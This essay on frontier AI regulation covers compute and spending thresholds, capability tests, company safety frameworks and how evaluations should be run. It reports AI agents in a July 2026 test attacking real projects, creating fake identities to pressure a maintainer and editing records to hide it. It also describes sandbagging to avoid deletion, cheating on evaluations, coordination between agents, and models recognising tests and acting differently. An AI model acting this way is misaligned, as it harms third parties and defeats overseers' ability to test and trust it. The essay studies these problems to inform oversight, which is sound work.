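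A compute threshold covers the leading companies more reliably than those behind them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the first company to reach a new ability will often be well over the threshold. But since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's index. A rule that covers only the leader may therefore give the public a few months' warning before an uncovered model has the same abilities.

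Moving the threshold does not solve this. As frontier training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are ordinary for their time, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle the larger number of models or raise the threshold. *The Closing Window* points out that regulators must lower it once dangerous models fall below it. Both concerns are valid, but a single threshold can't address both. The FRONTIER Act favours the first, since it would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them.

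### Covering the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI statutes cover large AI developers, whatever models they make. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office and has since moved to OpenAI, which such a rule would cover.

There is a good case for a company-wide rule even without a view on how fast algorithms improve. Much of what a regulator cares about concerns the company as a whole, such as how well it guards its model weights or what its staff may do with unfinished models. From the start, such a rule would have covered the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, however much compute went into it. It would also cover work that never becomes a named, released model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that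 most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers.

The FRONTIER Act uses company size too, but in a narrower way. A developer must first have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill then sorts these developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies:

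- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. It must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It also needs an assessment by a licensed verifier.

A developer has to pass the compute test first, so the spending tiers can only narrow the group that passes. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company's size alone would bring it under the rule. The following table applies these triggers to four invented companies, using an illustrative threshold of $1 billion in spending for the company-wide rule.

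| Invented company | Compute line of $10^{26}$ | FRONTIER Act tier | Company-wide rule at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a $3 \times 10^{26}$ model; $20 billion revenue, $30 billion spending | Covered | Very large | Covered |
| Same revenue and spending, but its best model took $6 \times 10^{25}$ | Not covered | None | Covered |
| Secretive laboratory with a $2 \times 10^{26}$ model; no revenue, $3 billion spending | Covered | Neither tier | Covered |
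| Start-up that distilled a strong model with $5 \times 10^{24}$; $100 million spending | Not covered | None | Not covered |

Under the bill, a company could spend billions of investors' money building a superintelligence for its own use, sell nothing, and avoid the duty to have a safety framework because it has no revenue. California's law has a similar gap because its revenue threshold is $500 million. The revenue test presumably protects young companies from paperwork they can't afford, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford it. Congress could drop the test from the bill's lower tier with little downside.

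Spending thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, which the bill's definition of development spending does not mention. Even so, $10 billion over three years is no longer extraordinary for a leading developer, and by 2028 ordinary developers may spend that much. The definition also gives companies a reason to book shared computers as a cost of serving customers. Accountants are familiar with this kind of problem, and it is probably easier to police than a disputed count of operations.

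None of these triggers covers the start-up in the last row, and some real companies come close to it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, matches GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. A spending threshold high enough to exempt small companies may therefore exempt some with very capable models. A low threshold without a compute test would cover carmakers and banks that spend heavily on AI but will never build a frontier model.

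A sensible rule would cover any developer that crosses either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, with the spending threshold limited to companies that build general-purpose models. That would add the second company in the table and subject the third to full duties. Covering the start-up would still require a trigger based on what its model can do.

### A classified test of ability

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision. Under this voluntary arrangement, a developer may ask whether a model under development is covered, and the government shares its assessments with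 developers "as appropriate".

Ability is a much better guide to danger than compute, and a test of ability would apply equally to a distilled model, a heavily practised one and a very large one. Keeping the test secret protects it, because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail or refuse them while keeping the underlying skill. A realistic hacking test may also contain unpublished weaknesses in real software, which the government has good reason to keep secret.

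But secret criteria make it hard for a company to know whether the government will review its model. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict this before a training run finishes. A review of up to 30 days affects launch dates, contracts and the schedule for the next model. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking that it treats competitors alike.

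De Mooy's remedy is modeled on export controls. For decades the United States has published the technical limits that bring a product under those controls, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Applied to AI, this would mean publishing which kinds of ability count and what evidence is needed to establish them, while keeping the test tasks classified.

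Publishing the ability threshold would let developers aim just below it, as they can with a compute threshold. This matters less if the test measures ability accurately, because a model that is really below an ability threshold is less dangerous, whereas one below a compute threshold may still be dangerous. The remaining risk is that a model hides its ability, and keeping the tasks secret guards against that better than keeping the pass mark secret. So there is a strong case for classifying the tasks but a weak one for classifying the whole framework, which De Mooy says the White House has done.

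Even a well-publicized ability test can't give De Mooy all the predictability she asks for, because developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The test also comes too late to trigger duties during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. And someone has to decide which of the thousands of existing models to test. Regulators therefore need to apply a直 simple public screen first, and compute and spending are the obvious candidates. De Mooy suggests such a screen herself. Its threshold could be fairly low, because a harmless model would leave the process after one round of testing.

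The current test covers fewer dangers than frontier laws do. It measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The test is also voluntary, so developers can decline to take it. According to the July commentary, Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for the White House's review. The commentary predicted that Kimi K3 would become the most capable open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights.

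## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

Once a rule covers a model, capability thresholds determine which further safeguards the developer must apply. Developers wrote most of the existing thresholds into their own safety frameworks before any law required it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

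### How a threshold is built

A capability threshold begins with a specific way that harm could happen. Suppose a small group of people with science degrees but no experience handling pathogens wants to make a known biological weapon, and lack of expertise is their main obstacle. The dangerous capability is then helping people like them succeed where they would otherwise fail.

A developer can't test that ability directly because the test would itself be a crime. It has to use a measurable sign, such as how specialists grade the model's advice or how much better volunteers do at harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. The developer then decides how much improvement is too much and lists the safeguards required at that level.

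Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that screen for dangerous content, exemptions only for trusted users, continual attempts to find ways past the filters, and tighter security. The policy does not quantify "significantly", so deciding whether a model meets the threshold requires judgment.

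"Help" also has to be measured against a baseline. In a hypothetical example, 5% of novices complete a test task with the tools of 2023, 15% with model A, 25% with its successor B, and 35% with model C. The developer's threshold is a gain of 20 percentage points. Each model improves on the previous one by only 10 points, so none crosses the threshold if the developer compares it with what was already on sale. B does cross it when compared with the tools of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline, so gains across successive models add up.

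### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

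| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic training; at a second threshold, a substitute for the scarce experts whom novel weapons require | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: help to experts with new ones, or the whole process without people | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
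| Cyberattack | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: new attacks on hardened targets without human help | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially faster AI progress, or automation of any Google team that works on improving AI |
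| Loss of control | Wide access, heavy reliance and enough capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible | No separate threshold; safeguards against misaligned models apply at the levels above | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control |

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. It covers only the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic addresses other risks in other documents. A regulator that enforced only this policy would have no cyber threshold to apply to Anthropic, whose Mythos model prompted the June executive order.

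Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattack refer to expected harm, which makes them partly risk thresholds. A tester therefore can't determine whether a model has reached them by examining the model alone.

Anthropic's threshold for loss of control depends on how a model is used. A model with no access to anything important doesn't cross it, but the same model might if Anthropic let it help train and test its successors. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold just by changing what it uses an existing model for.

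### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates. It meets the first if, without human intervention, it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It meets the second if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A hardened system is one that its owner has deliberately secured.

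People disagreed about this wording after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Several safety advocates argued that the models had already reached Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI rated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but saw room for dispute. It was unclear whether the flaws the models had used satisfied the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

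OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in that incident. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so.

OpenAI based the rating on its own benchmarks and on expert-led assessments, in which Astra produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its announcement gives no breakdown by severity, and a browser and an operating system are limited evidence for "many" critical systems. The announcement also describes the threshold more loosely than the framework does, replacing "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step" and omitting the phrase about severity.

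Better evidence for the second condition came three months later. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike an earlier network that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

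GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get from them.

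The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating. The results fit most of the second condition well. The models worked from a general goal without human help. The institute also observed original security research that it had not seen on its networks before, which is good evidence of "novel strategies".

The term "end-to-end" fits less well because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold in the network, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside.

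Whether Zero Energy counts as "hardened" is also debatable. It followed many standard defensive practices, but it was smaller than most company networks and had no security team watching for intruders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Astra's average evasion score was 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters most against active defenders, which Zero Energy lacked, so the Zero Energy test left out an area in which Astra had barely improved.

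The rating was reasonable, particularly since a developer that waited for perfect evidence would probably have rated Astra too late. But the written threshold did not determine the rating. A company that wanted to rate the same results High could have cited Irregular's finding and argued that a network without defenders was not hardened. Sol's failures on Zero Energy give some support to OpenAI's lower rating for that model, although the institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

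### What the rating required

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. It must also "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. Read literally, the framework lets development resume once OpenAI has written the standards, even if it has not implemented them, and leaves OpenAI to judge what is sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

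After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. From 7 August it also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted the large run it had paused. OpenAI could say that it had specified the necessary standards by then. A critic could reply that the company had spent three weeks continuing to develop a model it suspected was Critical. The framework gives no outsider the authority to decide who is right.

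The safeguards at release addressed both criminal use of Astra and unauthorized actions by Astra itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its hacking restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring provided further protection. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber functions.

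These are large improvements, but the framework contains no figure to compare them with, so OpenAI could also have called the safeguards sufficient if Astra had refused 80% of those requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

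OpenAI's announcement of 7 August followed a pattern that Anthropic had written into its policy in 2024. Anthropic had at first relied on tests chosen in advance, but then began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place. A model that might have crossed a threshold therefore needed the safeguards. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger biological and chemical protections as a precaution.

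This approach makes the developer bear the burden of uncertainty, which is sensible when the safeguards are affordable. Filters for a narrow set of biological questions, for example, inconvenience few customers. If the filters prove unnecessary, the developer has lost much less than it would by releasing a dangerous model without them.

Thresholds for automated AI research have been harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it used at the time, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models of that strength.

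Anthropic has since revised this threshold twice, in April and July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and the increase is plausibly due in large part to automation.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally gains a factor of 3 a year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, for a total of $3 \times 3 = 9$. Two years' progress would be a factor of $9^2 = 81$. A factor of 18, though twice the usual 9, would be only $\log 18 / \log 9 \approx 1.3$ years' progress.

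In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not trigger the second test if they doubled a rate of progress that would otherwise have fallen by half. The overall rate would be unchanged, so the trend might simply continue rather than accelerate. This is consistent with the threshold's purpose, which is to detect runaway self-improvement, but AI could be responsible for half the pace of research at the company without triggering the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

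### Commitments that changed as models improved

Some revisions corrected thresholds set at the wrong level. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive independently. It had set that threshold before it understood the danger well, and it concluded that this level of ability did not justify the safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a way around the filters than from theft. The argument is plausible, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

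The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

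Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

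Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor lacks such measures. Anthropic considers that situation likely, and it is also where a promise to pause would hurt the company most.

OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 to allow a similar exception. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The company has also interpreted its safeguard requirements narrowly. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach the High threshold for cyberattack capability, and in February 2026 critics complained that it lacked the required protections against misaligned behaviour.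 OpenAI replied that these protections were required only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown.

The companies have thus been fairly willing to add filters and write reports when they were unsure about a threshold, but less willing to keep a promise that could require them to stop while a competitor continued. OpenAI's pauses in August are a partial exception, but they were short and covered only some of its work.

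### Who should write the thresholds

A government can enforce the thresholds that companies write, as the state laws largely do, or it can write its own.

Companies can quickly correct mistakes in their own thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in April, the one for novel weapons in May, and the research threshold again in July. A legislature would have needed a new law each time, and an agency would probably have needed months of consultation. If Congress had written Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying into law, companies might still be spending money on safeguards that Anthropic no longer considers necessary. Developers also know which safeguards they can operate.

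Enforcing a company's own thresholds is harder than it looks because the policy people discuss may not be the one the company is legally bound to follow. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, and a regulator may be able to enforce only the document written to meet legal requirements.

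Government thresholds would address the competitive pressure that both companies cite when they loosen their own thresholds. If every developer has to stop at the same point, none loses customers to a rival for stopping there. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments. The argument is weaker for open-weight models from abroad, because a government can bind a foreign competitor only if it has some means of enforcement, such as controlling access to its domestic market.

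Governments need technical staff to write such thresholds, and Britain's AI Security Institute shows that they can hire them. Its experience also shows why a law should define a threshold by an ability, such as compromising a defended company network without human help, and not by a particular test. The institute spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. If a law had named Zero Energy as its test, the test would already need replacing.

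It would be better for government to define the harm, the capability and a minimum level for every developer, and for companies to choose the tests and safeguards, subject to review. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks could lead to a similar arrangement. Companies could still adopt stricter thresholds and revise them freely as long as they still met the minimum. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI and its critics read the same definition of Critical differently, and only OpenAI's reading had any effect.

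## What required tests can show, and who runs them

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold will rely mostly on evaluations. If a law requires "adequate testing" without further detail, the developer can choose almost everything that affects the score.

### What a test order has to specify

A useful order names the exact version of the model, because developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints, and two with the same public name can differ a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, a month after the model's launch. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so an approval based on the April checkpoint would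 already have been out of date.

How much a test can show also depends on the tester's access. A tester with only the public chat interface sees what customers see. One with deeper access can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, inspect its internal activity, and compare it with versions the developer never released. Deeper access adds little when testing a model's knowledge of chemistry, but it helps a lot in finding out why a model misbehaved.

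The regulator also needs test results both with the model's filters on and with them off, clearly labelled, because the two call for different remedies. Tests with the filters on show what customers would get, and if the results are alarming, the developer should improve the filters. Tests with the filters off show roughly what a thief would get by stealing the weights, so alarming results there mean the developer should guard the weights better.

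Elicitation is the easiest part of testing to skimp on. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured ability, and even how fast the whole field appears to be advancing. A developer that wanted a low score could get one without falsifying anything by setting that limit too low. The order could require testers to keep raising the limit until the score stops improving, and to report the score at each limit.

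Regulators also need a human comparison to interpret a score. If a model solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems, they can't tell whether that is worrying without knowing how people do on the same problems with the same time and tools. The comparison group has to match the people the threshold concerns, since comparing a model with professors reveals little about how much it would help novices.

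Even when a computer can check a model's answer, it usually can't check how the model got it. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because the automated monitor misses some. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model does the intended task, and someone has to read the records of at least a sample of runs.

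Finally, the report should list every run, including the ones the tester threw out, with a reason for each.

### Why a failed task proves less than a passed one

A capability test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. If an agent breaks into a test network once in ten genuine attempts, it can break into that network. If it fails all ten times, the tester knows only that this version failed with these tools and this much computing. A better prompt or a larger budget might have made the difference. Testers usually have a few weeks to find the model's best performance, while customers and criminals will have months, and there are many more of them.

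Models sometimes fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Tests of behaviour, which are meant to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, have the opposite asymmetry. AISI calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do. One act of sabotage shows that the model will sabotage something in at least some circumstances, but a hundred runs without sabotage are much weaker evidence that it won't. The strength of that evidence can be partly calculated.

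### How many clean runs are enough

Let $p$ be the chance that a model misbehaves in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a tester would see 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows the cost of the runs at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy.

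| Clean runs, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $5,040 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | $504 million |

A 1% bound on the failure rate is acceptable for a fault that wastes a few hours of someone's time, but too high for an attack on a power grid, especially if customers give the model millions of tasks a day. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, which is infeasible for long, realistic tasks. Short, cheap tests can be run that many times, but they least resemble the work in which serious misbehaviour would occur.

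The bound is easy to abuse. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 runs without a failure. If the developer runs twenty batches, the chance that at least one is clean is about 63%, and it could submit that one without disclosing the others. This is the main reason to make testers report every run.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they often aren't. If a tester runs each of ten scenarios 30 times, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide about as much information as ten. Ten clean results only put an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Even independent runs support conclusions only about situations like those in the test, and nobody knows how to draw a random sample of what customers will ask next year.

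### The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute

The runs in one of AISI's cyber evaluations turned out not to be independent because the agents were helping each other. This was a small part of a serious incident.

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, to compare the networks. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

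In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

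AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both steps were standard in its cyber tests. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The activity began on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

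The testers misconfigured a prompt, which explains part of the behaviour. In a number of runs, the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that a model with alignment training needed to be told.

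Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the misbehaviour in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester who made only ten runs would have had about a 1-in-10 chance of seeing nothing wrong. An agent working alone might have misbehaved less often, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts it had left behind.

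A law that orders dangerous tests should include safety rules for the testers, and the incident suggests several:

- Agents get internet access only when the tester can justify it for that particular test.
- Someone, or some program, watches each run live and can stop it.
- The tester confirms beforehand that the model can solve the task in the intended way. In another AISI test, which a misconfiguration had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own testing systems.
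- The containment works even if the model behaves badly. AISI (2026) drew the same lesson in its October follow-up.
- The tester reports incidents and warns the people affected.

AISI has adopted versions of the first four and did the last even though no statute required it. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report incidents, but it apparently would not require an outside laboratory to report the same accident.

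Safety rules can delay tests and make them less realistic. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it made the changes, and could not resume most of its testing until the end of September. A regulator that depended on one laboratory would have gone without that evidence for about two months, during which OpenAI released its first model with a Critical cyber rating. Tighter containment probably also makes a test look more artificial, and models are already good at detecting that.

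### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. Test environments contain many clues. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, even though AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

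In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being evaluated in 1–2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for experimental models with more reinforcement learning. In later AISI tests cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

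These numbers count different things, so they don't form a single trend. Considering that a situation might be a test is also weaker than concluding that it is one, and much weaker than acting differently because of it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act differently. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

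Hobbhahn reports that a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased that awareness. If this holds for current models, tests make them look safer than they are. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, since more capable models should also be better at hiding their awareness.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can severely weaken a rule based on good behaviour. Imagine that a regulator requires 300 clean runs, and that the model considers it might be under test in 96% of them. That leaves 12 runs in which it apparently didn't. If only those 12 are good evidence about ordinary use, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%, not the 1% the regulator assumed. The regulator would need about 7,500 runs to get 300 of that kind. This calculation is pessimistic, because many models will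 behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, and a model that suspects a test everywhere may suspect one in real work too. But a regulator can't assume that either applies to a particular model without measuring it.

A pass mark for good behaviour could even make matters worse. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that behaves well or one that is better at recognising when it is being tested, and both would get the same score.

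The excuse that a model misbehaved only because it thought the situation was unreal deserves little credit. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed AISI's incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A regulator would badly need to know which explanation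 is right, and these two organisations have the best access to the evidence.

A rule can reasonably hold a model back for misbehaving in a test, but good behaviour shouldn't be enough for release. At a minimum, the rule should make developers report how often the model suspected it was being tested and how its behaviour changed when it did. It also has to allow for evidence from actual use. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider use by its own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Running many tests in parallel doesn't help testers find behaviour that emerges only after days of continuous work.

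### Developers as testers of their own models

The developer has the best access, the most computing power and the staff who know the model. It also has the most to lose from a bad result, and it chooses what to test.

GPT-6 Astra did well in OpenAI's own test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. In September, AISI tested whether Astra would launch unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain, like the one Mythos 5 attempted in July. Astra attacked more often in these simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be correct because the tests covered different kinds of misconduct, but a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was better behaved in general.

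A developer's wording can matter as much as its choice of tests. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of progress is a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

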